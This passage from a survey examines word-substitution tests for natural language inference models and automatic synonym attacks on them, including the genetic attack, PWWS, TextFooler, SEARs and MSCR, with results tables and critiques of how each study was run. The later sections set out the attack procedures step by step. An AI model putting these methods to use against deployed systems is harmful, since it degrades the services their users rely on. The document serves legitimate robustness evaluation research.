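The lookup in the last row is a simple program that finds the two differing words in WordNet. It returns "entailment" if they are synonyms or the new word is more general, "neutral" if the new word is more specific, and "contradiction" if they are antonyms or share a hypernym at most two links up. It uses the previous section's context-blind labelling as a classifier. It does well here because the sentences are plain captions, which rarely contain words like "no" or "every".

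KIM's dictionary knowledge raised accuracy over ESIM by less than one percentage point on SNLI but by almost 18 points on Breaking NLI. The SNLI test set hardly required that knowledge, so a model could reach human accuracy without it, and nobody had noticed that models lacked it.

Accuracy also varied enormously between groups of words:

| Group | Example | ESIM | KIM | WordNet lookup |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
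| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 99.7% | 92.1% | 70.5% |
| Colours | red, blue | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Drinks | lemonade, beer | 63.7% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 35.9% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 25.4% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 21.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100.0% |

Glockner and colleagues conclude from KIM's results that the test requires only lexical knowledge. KIM's results on the planet examples complicate this conclusion. KIM has access to WordNet, which relates every pair of planets in the set correctly, yet it got 95% of these examples wrong, so a model can receive a fact without using it.

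### Why the models failed

Glockner and colleagues suspected that the models confused words with similar vectors, such as "Greek" and "Italian". To test this, they sorted the contradictions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They did so for Decomposable Attention, which never adjusts its word vectors during training:

| Similarity of the two words | Accuracy |
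|---|---:|
| 0.5–0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 42.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 29.7% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20.2% |

The closer the vectors, the more often the model missed the contradiction.

ESIM does adjust its vectors, so it can learn to keep "red" and "blue" apart if the training data contradicts one with the other often enough. For each swap in the test, Glockner and colleagues counted the SNLI contradictions that had the old word in the premise and the new word in the hypothesis:

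| Training contradictions with this word pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

A handful of examples was enough, but ESIM seems to have needed them for each pair separately. Twenty countries form 380 ordered pairs, whereas a dictionary needs only twenty entries, each saying that the word names a country. (The counts do not completely isolate this effect. Word pairs that often occur together, such as two colours, tend to consist of common words, which a model learns better anyway.)

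The high synonym scores, the one apparent success, probably don't show that the models learned what the words mean. All three models trained without WordNet beat the WordNet lookup on synonyms, and ESIM got nearly every one right. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to word overlap. A model that has learned to associate shared words with entailment tends to predict that label when two sentences differ by only one word. It can therefore get the synonyms right without having learned that "happy" means "joyful", and it gets many contradictions wrong for the same reason. ESIM's accuracy of only about 61% on pairs outside the synonym group fits this explanation. The test set has no control that could confirm it or rule it out, such as replacing "happy" with an unrelated word like "tall" and checking whether the model still predicts entailment.

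### Antonyms in more varied text

Breaking NLI consists of captions, but Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on MultiNLI, whose texts range from fiction to telephone conversations. Their program took single sentences from the development set and chose a sense for each noun and adjective with the Lesk algorithm, which compares dictionary definitions with the surrounding words. It then substituted a WordNet antonym of the chosen sense. Each original sentence and its altered version became a new pair labeled "contradiction", for a total of 3,295 pairs.

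Choosing a word sense did not make the labels fully reliable. Three annotators judged 100 of the pairs, and at least two accepted the contradiction label for 86. Naik and colleagues list metaphors and conversational filler among the failures. In one pair, a sentence about changing "the tone of people's voice" ends with "yes" in one version and "no" in the other.

Six models of the time scored between 3.6% and 36.4%, while random guessing would have given 33%. Wrong labels cannot account for scores that low. In about 87% of the errors, the model answered "entailment", which again suggests that the models relied on word overlap.

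Naik and colleagues then compared antonym pairs that two of the models both got right with pairs that both got wrong. Contradictions in the training data included 89.8% of the first group and 57.2% of the second, so having seen a pair helped but did not guarantee success. The type of antonym also mattered. In a sample of 100 successes, 99 involved complementary antonyms, where one word or the other must apply, such as "dead" and "alive". Relational antonyms, such as "buy" and "sell", made up 20 of 100 failures but only one of the successes.

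### Pretraining closed most of the gap

Models that merely learned better sentence vectors from the same NLI data made no progress on Breaking NLI. Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, reported 65.1% for their own model and 65.6% for InferSent, an earlier one. The change came with models that had first learned from huge amounts of ordinary text. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, tested BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, and MT-DNN, which adds training on nine language tasks:

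| Model | Breaking NLI |
|---|---:|
| BERT, base size | 92.2% |
| BERT, large size | 94.2% |
| MT-DNN, base size | 92.9% |
| MT-DNN, large size | 94.8% |

The larger versions reached the human estimate of 94.1% within about a year of the test's publication. Chien and Kalita compared these figures with ESIM's 65.6%, but they had fine-tuned their models on MultiNLI, and ESIM scored 74.9% when its training data included MultiNLI. The smaller gap of about 17 points is still large, and pretraining is the most likely explanation. Ordinary text about Mars and Venus makes it clear that they are two planets, whether or not an NLI dataset mentions them.

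This did not make the models good at inference in general. In the same study, large BERT answered only 31% correctly on pairs where the hypothesis repeats consecutive words from the premise but does not follow from it. All the models almost always judged that "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" entails "The actor helped the lawyers". BERT's failure on negated sentences in MoNLI, described in the previous section, is another example.

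There are few published results for large language models. *Lost in Inference* (2024) notes that developers of these models rarely evaluate them on NLI tasks. The closest result to a Breaking NLI score comes from *Curriculum* (2022), a benchmark that combines some Breaking NLI items with items from another source and reduces the labels to entailment and non-entailment. Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025), in *In the Mood for Inference*, gave this mixture to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, which recognised 6.7% of the entailments but 94.6% of the non-entailments. When they asked it to translate the sentences into logical formulas before answering, the figures rose to 25.0% and 97.3%.

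Zephyr's direct answers have an average accuracy of about 51% across the two labels, barely above chance. If its accuracy on each label stayed the same on a set with Breaking NLI's label proportions, its overall accuracy would be about 84%, slightly above KIM's. Because most of Breaking NLI's examples are contradictions, rarely predicting "entailment", as Zephyr does, would lower accuracy much less than predicting it too often, as the overlap models did.

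Noble and colleagues chose Zephyr because its training data was public, but results from it are weak evidence about stronger models. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, withstood antonym swaps in NLI better than fine-tuned models such as BERT. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) tested models on another set of inferences that people find trivial. The two versions of GPT-4 it tested scored 84% and 100%, and no other model scored above 53%. BERT had nearly solved Breaking NLI by 2019, so that test set is unlikely to distinguish between current models.

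### Common words as a clue to entailment

A model can still score high on such a set by using shortcuts, and pretraining introduces new ones. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM tended to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis was a statement attested in their training data, regardless of the premise. If a substitution produces a familiar statement, a model could therefore answer correctly without considering the swapped word.

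The familiarity of single words also matters, because a model could guess many entailments by preferring hypotheses with common words, as the previous section explained. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman tested whether models do this. They first looked up how common the verbs in four NLI datasets are. In all four, verbs were more frequent in the entailed hypotheses than in their premises, and less frequent in the hypotheses that did not follow than in their premises. In Levy/Holt, for example, the average frequency rose from 9.97 in the premises to 24.29 in the entailed hypotheses, and fell from 8.38 to 6.53 in the other pairs. The rise was much smaller in MultiNLI, from 69.30 in the premises to 72.71 in the entailed hypotheses.

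The pattern fits the tendency of general words to be more common. In WordNet, the more specific verbs, such as "whisper", have an average frequency of 4.13, while their hypernyms, such as "talk", average 12.18.

The researchers then split Levy/Holt into pairs that follow the pattern and pairs that oppose it. For example, a pair opposes it if the premise has "eat" and the entailed hypothesis has the rarer but more general "ingest". They scored each model by AUC, the percent chance that it rates a randomly chosen entailed pair above a randomly chosen non-entailed pair, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on a set of inferences called entailment graphs.

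| Model | Follows pattern | Opposes pattern | Follows, after fine-tuning | Opposes, after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 65.31 | 57.23 | 83.61 | 58.79 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.51 | 64.99 | 80.80 | 62.18 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.00 | 61.74 | 85.20 | 62.50 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.25 | 70.55 | 85.25 | 69.67 |

Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3-70B, the largest model, had the largest gap, 13.7 points. Fine-tuning widened its gap by about 2 points and those of the three smaller models by 10 to 17. The scores on opposing pairs are more informative than the gaps, because none of the four models improved on those pairs by more than 2 points and two got worse, while the smaller models gained between 7 and 18 points on pairs that follow the pattern. Judging by the combined score alone, the smaller models would seem to have become better at inference.

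The choice of training data may explain part of this. In the entailment graphs, the verbs of the entailed hypotheses are almost six times as frequent as those of their premises, by far the largest gap in the four datasets. However, Cheng and colleagues report similar results with other training sets. They sorted existing pairs rather than varying frequency alone, so the opposing pairs may be harder for other reasons too. They also caution that three of their four models were small.

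A hypernym test should include enough swaps like "eat" to "ingest", where the more general word is also the rarer one, so that a model can't score higher just by preferring common words.

### Asking about the verbs directly

A tester can also ask a model how two words are related without putting them in a sentence. *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024) did this for verbs with eight language models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. The verb pairs came from WordNet and from *HyperLex* (2016), a collection of 2,616 word pairs that people rated from 0 to 6 for how much one is a type of the other. Each set also included an equal number of added pairs that should not entail each other.

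They asked about every pair in three ways. The direct prompt asked which verb entails the other, if either does. The indirect prompt avoided the word "entail" and described a relation in which doing one thing means also doing the other. The reverse prompt asked, for example, whether "not talk" entails "not whisper", which holds exactly when "whisper" entails "talk". The WordNet prompts included a definition of each verb, so the models did not have to guess the sense. These were the accuracies for some of the models when the prompt contained no worked examples:

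| Model | Direct | Indirect | Reverse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.4% | 8.2% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1% | 33.4% | 60.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.2% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| NeuralChat-7B | 62.2% | 36.0% | 61.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 45.9% | 47.8% | 50.0% |

Answering "no entailment" every time would have scored 50%, so several of these results are worse than a model could get without knowing the relation. Vicuna's 50.0% in the last column comes from answering yes to every question. A model that knew the relation and understood the questions would do about equally well on all three forms of question, but GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 8% to 63%. Much of what the study measured must therefore be how each model handled a particular form of question. Accuracy also depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. With four of them in the direct prompt, Llama-3-8B rose from 40.5% to 71.1%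 on the HyperLex pairs, while NeuralChat fell from 57.9% to 50% because it no longer recognised any entailments.

Greco and colleagues counted 380 HyperLex verb pairs as entailments, but these include co-hyponyms and antonyms, which normally exclude each other. A model that correctly rejected such an entailment would be marked wrong. The WordNet results are therefore more trustworthy, and they support the modest conclusion that small models of 2023 and 2024 could not reliably identify which of two verbs entails the other.

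### Ignoring a real change and reacting to a harmless one

A model is insensitive if it keeps its answer when a substitution changes the correct one, and oversensitive if it changes its answer when the correct one stays the same. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) set out to study both problems in programming tasks. They took 50 exercises from LeetCode, a website that checks submitted programs with automatic tests, and altered the descriptions in up to ten cumulative steps. In one track, they deleted 10% of the remaining text at each step. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 4 replaced one word at a time, using obscure technical terms in one track and words that changed the task, such as "min" for "max", in the other.

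Ismailov and Asanova had six models current in mid-2025 write programs for the altered descriptions, then ran the programs on the tests for the original exercises. In the track with meaning-changing words, a pass therefore suggests that the model solved the original task and ignored the change. The name of the required function often identifies the exercise, so they ran each track again with a neutral name.

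| Change to the description | Passed, original function name | Passed, neutral name |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 90% of the text deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Ordinary words replaced by obscure terms | 56% | 46% |
| Words replaced to change the task | 46% | 34% |

The models performed similarly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each passed at least 80% of the tasks at every stage of deletion when the original name was kept, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 2 to 4 points after three or four steps. After ten meaning-changing swaps, most of them passed less than 30%. The other three models, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode, reason at length before they answer. Ismailov and Asanova tested them only on the word-replacement tracks with neutral names, and reasoning did not make them more sensitive to the wording. They returned to the original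 solution 4.0 points more often than their non-reasoning counterparts after obscure terms and 1.6 points more often after meaning-changing words, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

Ismailov and Asanova read the third row of the table as 54% adaptation, but that figure is the share of programs that failed the old tests, not the share that solved the new task. Broken programs also fail the old tests, and the models failed 8–15% of the unaltered exercises. Some altered tasks may also have the same answers as the originals, in which case a program that passes the old tests is correct. Keeping the original function name also makes the comparison unfair. If the name indicates a maximum and the description a minimum, the model has received conflicting instructions and may reasonably follow either.

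The obscure terms are a poor test of oversensitivity, because the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to write a subtly changed exercise that would not pass the same tests. In one case, a task about sequences of non-space "characters" became one about "phonemes" and then "morphemes". All six models still split the text at the spaces. This may be insensitivity or the most sensible reading of a description that no longer makes sense.

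*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) tests oversensitivity more cleanly by replacing a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis. For instance, a girl becomes a boy in both sentences. This changes the meaning of the sentences but not the inference between them, so the label stays the same. The replacements were generated with language models and fit the context at least as well as the original word. In a manual check of 100 items from each of three datasets, between 91% and 100% were fluent and correctly labelled.

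NLI models handled these variants well one at a time. When a model classified the original correctly, it also classified 97% of the variants correctly, a flip rate of about 3%. The researchers still conclude that models generalise poorly, because accuracy fell below its level on the originals when an item counted as solved only if more than about half of its variants were right. But this stricter score had to cross that level at some threshold, because its average over all possible thresholds equals ordinary accuracy on the variants, which was close to accuracy on the originals. The sharp decline at high thresholds does show inconsistency, and it was especially steep for Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B, the two large language models in the study.

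A tester needs both kinds of item because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. ESIM was almost perfectly stable under synonym swaps but missed 97% of the swaps between planets. Reducing one failure can also increase the other. In the programming study, the neutral function name made models more responsive to meaning-changing words but lowered their scores by 20 points when text was missing. Training has to address both failures for the same reason, as a later section explains.

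### From a test score to ordinary use

A fixed test set can identify a specific gap in a model's knowledge. Breaking NLI showed that ESIM confused countries but not colours, which its SNLI score could not reveal. That finding pointed to a remedy, since KIM's dictionary relations raised accuracy on countries from 25% to 71%.

The overall score is less informative because it depends on how many items the set includes from each group of words. Breaking NLI has 663 pairs of ordinals and 60 pairs of planets, which reflects how many usable sentences could be generated for each. ESIM leads the Residual-Stacked-Encoder by 3.4 points overall, but both would score about 60% if every group counted equally.

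The score also doesn't measure how often the gap matters in practice. Figures from Naik and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their best model on ordinary MultiNLI text got about 26% of the development items wrong, and in a sample of 100 such errors, five came from a missed antonym. Missed antonyms therefore account for errors on about 1.3% of all items, although the same model failed on 85% of the antonym test. People who write contradictions also tend to leave other clues, and simple models averaged 67% on the MultiNLI items that annotators had marked as containing antonyms, far above their scores on the constructed test. Neither dataset samples what people ask language models, so the 1.3% applies only to MultiNLI.

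A model that can answer an item without its nouns will look robust when a tester replaces one with a synonym, even if it doesn't know what the noun means. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from NLI items and found that models answering without written reasoning kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose items were written to mislead models.

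The researchers also wrote 368 new items that could not have been in any model's training data. All eight large language models kept more of their performance on new items written in MultiNLI's style than on new items without its clues, so memorised answers cannot explain the difference. The researchers recommend using new items where possible and reporting how well a model does when given only the hypothesis. In a substitution test, this hypothesis-only check would identify items that a model can label without comparing the two words.

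## Automatic search for the synonym that breaks a model

A synonym attack alters sentences for one model, using that model's answers to decide which word to replace next, whereas a fixed test set gives every model the same altered sentences. Results look far worse under attack. ESIM scored 65.6% on Breaking NLI, a fixed test set, but a 2019 attack cut its accuracy on SNLI from 86.5% to 5.1%. The difference comes partly from weaknesses in the model and partly from the power of the search.

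### The common procedure

Most synonym attacks need only black-box access. The attacker can submit texts and see the model's answers, usually with its confidence in them, but cannot inspect the model itself. Starting from a text that the model classifies correctly, the typical program works as follows:

1. It lists candidate replacements for each word, taken from a dictionary, word vectors or a language model.
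2. It ranks the words by their influence on the model's answer.
3. It filters the candidates for the most influential word, discarding those that have the wrong part of speech, fit the context badly or change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score.
4. It substitutes the remaining candidate that does the most damage to the model's confidence in the correct answer.
5. It stops if the answer has changed, and otherwise moves on to the next word.

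*TextAttack* (2020), a software library that reimplements many published attacks, describes each attack by its goal, source of replacements, constraints and search method. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) compares different pairings of replacement source and search algorithm. Separating the two is useful because a poor search misses real weaknesses in the model, whereas a poor source of synonyms leads to false reports of weakness.

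### Three early attacks

| | Genetic attack (2018) | PWWS (2019) | TextFooler (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 8 nearest words in counter-fitted vectors, cut to 4 by a language model | WordNet synonyms, plus names | up to 50 nearest words in counter-fitted vectors |
| Choice of word | random, favouring words with many neighbours | influence of the word and effect of its best synonym | influence of the word |
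| Search | recombines a population of altered texts | one word after another | one word after another |

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Their program makes 60 copies of a text and replaces one word in each. It then selects pairs of copies, favouring those that come closest to fooling the model, and merges each pair by taking every word at random from one copy or the other. It replaces one more word in each merged copy and repeats the cycle for up to 20 generations. With four candidates per replacement, the program can try nearly 5,000 versions of a single text.

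The main target was a small neural network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. It classified one review as negative with 78% confidence. The program replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", and the network then classified the review as positive with 60% confidence. The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of their words on average. Without the merging step, it succeeded on only 52%. On SNLI, the program could alter only the hypothesis, which averages nine words, and the attack succeeded 70% of the time.

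PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its synonyms directly from WordNet. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, rank the words of a text by two quantities. The first is saliency, the confidence that the model loses when an "unknown word" marker takes the place of the word. For a text x with correct label y and a word wᵢ:

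Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ unknown)

The second, ΔPᵢ, is the confidence that the model loses when the most damaging synonym takes the word's place. The score combines them:

Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ · exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

The program replaces words in descending order of H until the answer changes. Because saliencies lie between −1 and 1, the exponential weights differ little and ΔP usually decides the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "funny" has a saliency of 0.30 and "strange" has one of 0.05. The weight of "funny" is then only e^0.25, or about 1.28, times that of "strange". If the best synonym for "strange" has a ΔP of 0.20 and the best one for "funny" has a ΔP of 0.10, the program replaces "strange" first.

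In one IMDB review, replacing only "funny" with "laughable" changed a model's prediction from positive, with 97% confidence, to negative. WordNet lists the two words as synonyms, but a laughable film is usually a bad one, so the change in prediction was partly justified. In a news story about South Korean uranium experiments, replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" changed the predicted topic from science to world news. This change was less justified, although many readers would have chosen world news for the original story.

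PWWS also replaces names. It replaces a name with the one of the same type that occurs most often in texts from the other categories, so a place name is replaced with another place name. The new name is not a synonym, and it may be valid evidence for a topic classifier.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which scores a word's influence by deleting it and measuring the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer. If the deletion changes the answer, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new answer to the score. It skips function words such as "the" and "none", then gathers candidate replacements whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word's. It removes those that fail a part-of-speech check or fall below a sentence-similarity threshold. If several remaining candidates change the answer, the program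 uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, and on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing 18.5%. It needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review and 60 per SNLI pair.

All three attacks succeeded on at least 97% of IMDB reviews when the target was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order. PWWS changed 3.4% of the words, TextFooler 5.1% and the genetic attack 14.7%. These figures don't rank the methods reliably, because the networks differed and Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words. The results on SNLI are even less comparable. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler's 95.8% success rate with the genetic attack's 70%, but the genetic attack had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, while any wrong label counted as a success for TextFooler.

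Several later attacks take their candidate replacements from masked language models such as BERT. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) traces this development and introduces another genetic attack.

### How PPDB and WordNet enter through word vectors

The genetic attack and TextFooler never look up a synonym, but both depend on lexical resources indirectly. Both use counter-fitted vectors, which someone has moved after training so that opposites no longer lie close together. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, minimise the sum of three penalties. With d for the distance between two words after the adjustment (1 minus their cosine similarity) and d₀ for the distance before it, these are:

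- for every listed pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two words apart until their vectors are at right angles
- for every listed pair of synonyms, d, which pulls them together
- for every pair of words that started close together, max(0, d − d₀), which discourages old neighbours from drifting apart

The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop and changes the nearest neighbours considerably:

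| Word | Nearest neighbours before | Nearest neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The synonym pairs are those marked "equivalent" in XXXL, the largest and least accurate size of PPDB 2.0. The antonyms come from PPDB pairs marked "exclusive" and from WordNet. Mrkšić and colleagues did not use WordNet's hand-built synonyms, so the synonyms come only from pairs that a classifier labeled "equivalent". As the first section explained, these pairs were often not strictly equivalent in meaning.

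The vocabulary had 76,427 words but only 31,828 synonym pairs, so even if no word appeared twice, at least 12,000 words would have no listed synonym. Many of the substitutions in an attack are therefore not listed in any resource, and pair words only because their vectors ended up close together, like "London" for "British". A part-of-speech check would remove that one, but not "overpriced" for "expensive", which adds a complaint to a neutral description.

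Some false synonyms also remain after counter-fitting. Mrkšić and colleagues list eight word pairs that were much too similar in one set of vectors. Counter-fitting corrected four of them, including "south" and "north", but not "dinner" and "breakfast" or "groom" and "bride".

Jin and colleagues describe an error in which TextFooler changes "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". If the premise mentions only a kid, the correct label is no longer entailment but neutral, yet a model that answers "neutral" counts as fooled.

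### Rules that break many inputs

Such an attack produces one altered text at a time, and a developer may find it hard to see what hundreds of these texts have in common. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) instead searched for substitution rules, which they called SEARs, that cause errors on many inputs.

Their program paraphrases a sentence by translating it into French or Portuguese and back, and keeps the paraphrases that change a model's correct answer. It turns each one into a rule by taking the smallest difference from the original, such as replacing "What" with "Which", and adds versions of the rule that include the neighbouring words or their parts of speech. It then keeps only the rules that preserve the meaning in at least 90% of cases, as judged by a score from the translation models. Replacing "What" with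 "Which" fails this check because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", but the narrower rule that applies only before a noun passes. Finally, the program picks a small set of rules that together cause errors on as many different inputs as possible, and a person decides which of them reveal real faults.

| Task | Rule | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---:|
| Questions about images | "What" → "Which" before a noun | 3.9% |
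| Questions about images | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | "is" → "was" | 4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | "movie" → "film" | 2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | "film" → "movie" | 1% |

These flip rates are far lower than TextFooler's success rates. A rule makes the same change everywhere, whereas an attack can pick a different word for each text. The flip rates are also calculated over all previously correct answers, including those to questions that don't contain the word, so the rate is higher among the questions a rule actually changes. Still, four rules together flipped more than 10% of the image model's correct answers.

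The rules are also easier to act on. The image model's failure on "Which" has an obvious cause, since its training data contained no questions that began with that word.

### An attack with a Ukrainian dictionary

Attacks in other languages often have to work without counter-fitted vectors. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, found "bad" and "not good" among the 15 nearest neighbours of "good" in ordinary Ukrainian vectors. They used a synonym dictionary of 15,000 entries instead. Because Ukrainian words change their endings with case, gender, number and tense, a program inflected each synonym to match the word it replaced.

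One study fine-tuned three pretrained models for three tasks and then attacked them. The tasks were giving reviews one to five stars, sorting headlines by topic and detecting manipulative posts on Telegram. In the simplest test, a program tried replacing the thousand most frequent words with their synonyms, one swap at a time, and kept the most harmful swap for each text. This lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 12.6 percentage points.

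Attacks that could change several words reduced accuracy more. An adapted TextFooler reduced it by 10.6 to 40.3 points. The largest drop, from 76.28% to 36.01%, was for a Ukrainian model on the reviews and took about 113 queries per text. BERT-Attack, which takes its candidate replacements from a masked language model, reduced accuracy by 10.6 to 27.0 points.

Mudryi and Ignatenko then gave GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024, texts on which the attacks had already fooled the smaller models. Each row covers 600 texts:

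| Attack | Texts | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TextFooler | reviews | 44.00% | 29.00% | 15.00 |
| TextFooler | headlines | 61.83% | 61.00% | 0.83 |
| TextFooler | Telegram posts | 80.00% | 73.12% | 6.88 |
| BERT-Attack | reviews | 28.83% | 21.00% | 7.83 |
| BERT-Attack | headlines | 62.83% | 52.00% | 10.83 |
| BERT-Attack | Telegram posts | 71.95% | 64.20% | 7.75 |

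The paper's abstract gives the range of drops as 6.9 to 15.0 points, which leaves out the headlines that TextFooler altered, where the drop amounts to five texts. The 15-point drop is in predicting star ratings, a task GPT-4o already got wrong more than half the time before the texts were altered.

Some of the altered texts had a different correct answer. In one headline, Formula 1 "teams" became "commands", a sense mismatch, since the Ukrainian word can mean either. The ten replacements that most often broke a model under BERT-Attack include "billion" to "million" and "wonderful" to "good". Changing "wonderful" to "good" could justify lowering a review's rating by one star. When Mudryi and Ignatenko checked samples by hand, they accepted only 23% to 51% of the substitutions, depending on the method and dataset. The drops therefore include both real failures and correct responses to a changed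 text, in unknown proportions.

### One changed word in a mathematics problem

The most striking recent results come from *MSCR* (2025), an attack on mathematical reasoning that changes one word of the question. It collects candidates from three sources:

- the ten words closest to the original in the target model's own word vectors
- up to five WordNet synonyms, ranked by similarity to the original word
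- any word to which BERT gives a probability above 10% when it has to fill the gap

The program substitutes the candidates one by one, without ranking the words by influence, and has the target model solve each altered question. It stops at the first answer that differs from the reference answer. A second language model, qwen3-max-preview, must then confirm that the answer is wrong.

The study covered twelve open models and two benchmarks. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and MATH500 is a harder set of 500 problems.

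| Model | GSM8K drop in points | MATH500 drop in points | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.89 | 26.40 | 85.90% | 36.01% | 76.20% | 49.80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.28 | 21.60 | 94.09% | 54.81% | 83.20% | 61.60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37.68 | 35.40 | 90.75% | 53.07% | 47.00% | 11.60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.33 | 24.00 | 83.02% | 47.69% | 30.60% | 6.60% |
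| Gemma-2-27B | 32.91 | 29.30 | 92.65% | 59.74% | 68.30% | 39.00% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.70 | 25.20 | 94.54% | 63.84% | 81.40% | 56.20% |
| Llama-3-70B | 28.43 | 12.60 | 93.86% | 65.43% | 57.60% | 45.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.55 | 18.00 | 83.09% | 57.54% | 81.20% | 63.20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.55 | 14.20 | 93.71% | 68.16% | 92.80% | 78.60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.22 | 19.40 | 97.73% | 75.51% | 89.80% | 70.40% |
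| Gemma-3-27B | 20.31 | 17.00 | 98.10% | 77.79% | 92.00% | 75.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 18.80 | 13.80 | 94.39% | 75.59% | 93.00% | 79.20% |

The questions altered for Gemma-3-27B also lowered the scores of two OpenAI models. On GSM8K, the reasoning model o3 fell by 15.88 points, from 97.41% to 81.53%, and GPT-4o fell by 17.21 points, from 96.28% to 79.07%. On MATH500, o3 fell by 6.80 points and GPT-4o by 7.80.

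*MSCR* also reports that answers grew longer under attack, up to 2.14 times the original length on average for Gemma-3-4B. Selection may explain part of this, because the search keeps attempts that produce wrong answers, and wrong answers may well be longer.

### Did the changed word cause the error?

The twelve open models ran at a temperature of 0.6, at which a model chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Each candidate synonym therefore gives the model another chance to make a mistake unrelated to the substitution, and the search needs only one mistake to succeed. If a model errs at random on 1% of tries, the probability of at least one error in 50 tries is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

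The search can easily make that many tries. One of the GSM8K questions that *MSCR* prints has 35 words, so two usable candidates per word would allow 70 tries, and the three sources can supply up to 24 candidates per word. With 50 independent tries per question, a 1.7% chance of a random error on each try would be enough to produce the largest GSM8K drop in the table, and a 0.4% chance would produce the smallest.

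This calculation unrealistically assumes that a model is equally likely to err on every question it normally answers correctly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gets 5.6% of the unaltered questions wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, 50 tries would produce at least one wrong answer on about 94% of all questions, but the model still answered three quarters correctly after the attack. Its errors must be concentrated on certain questions, so nobody can work out from the published accuracies how much of the attack's success is due to luck.

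To measure how much luck contributes, a tester could run a control experiment that submits the unaltered question as many times as the search submits altered ones, and count how often at least one answer is wrong. *MSCR* reports no such control. It repeated the whole experiment three times with very similar results, but the search had the same number of chances each time, so luck would contribute about equally to every repetition.

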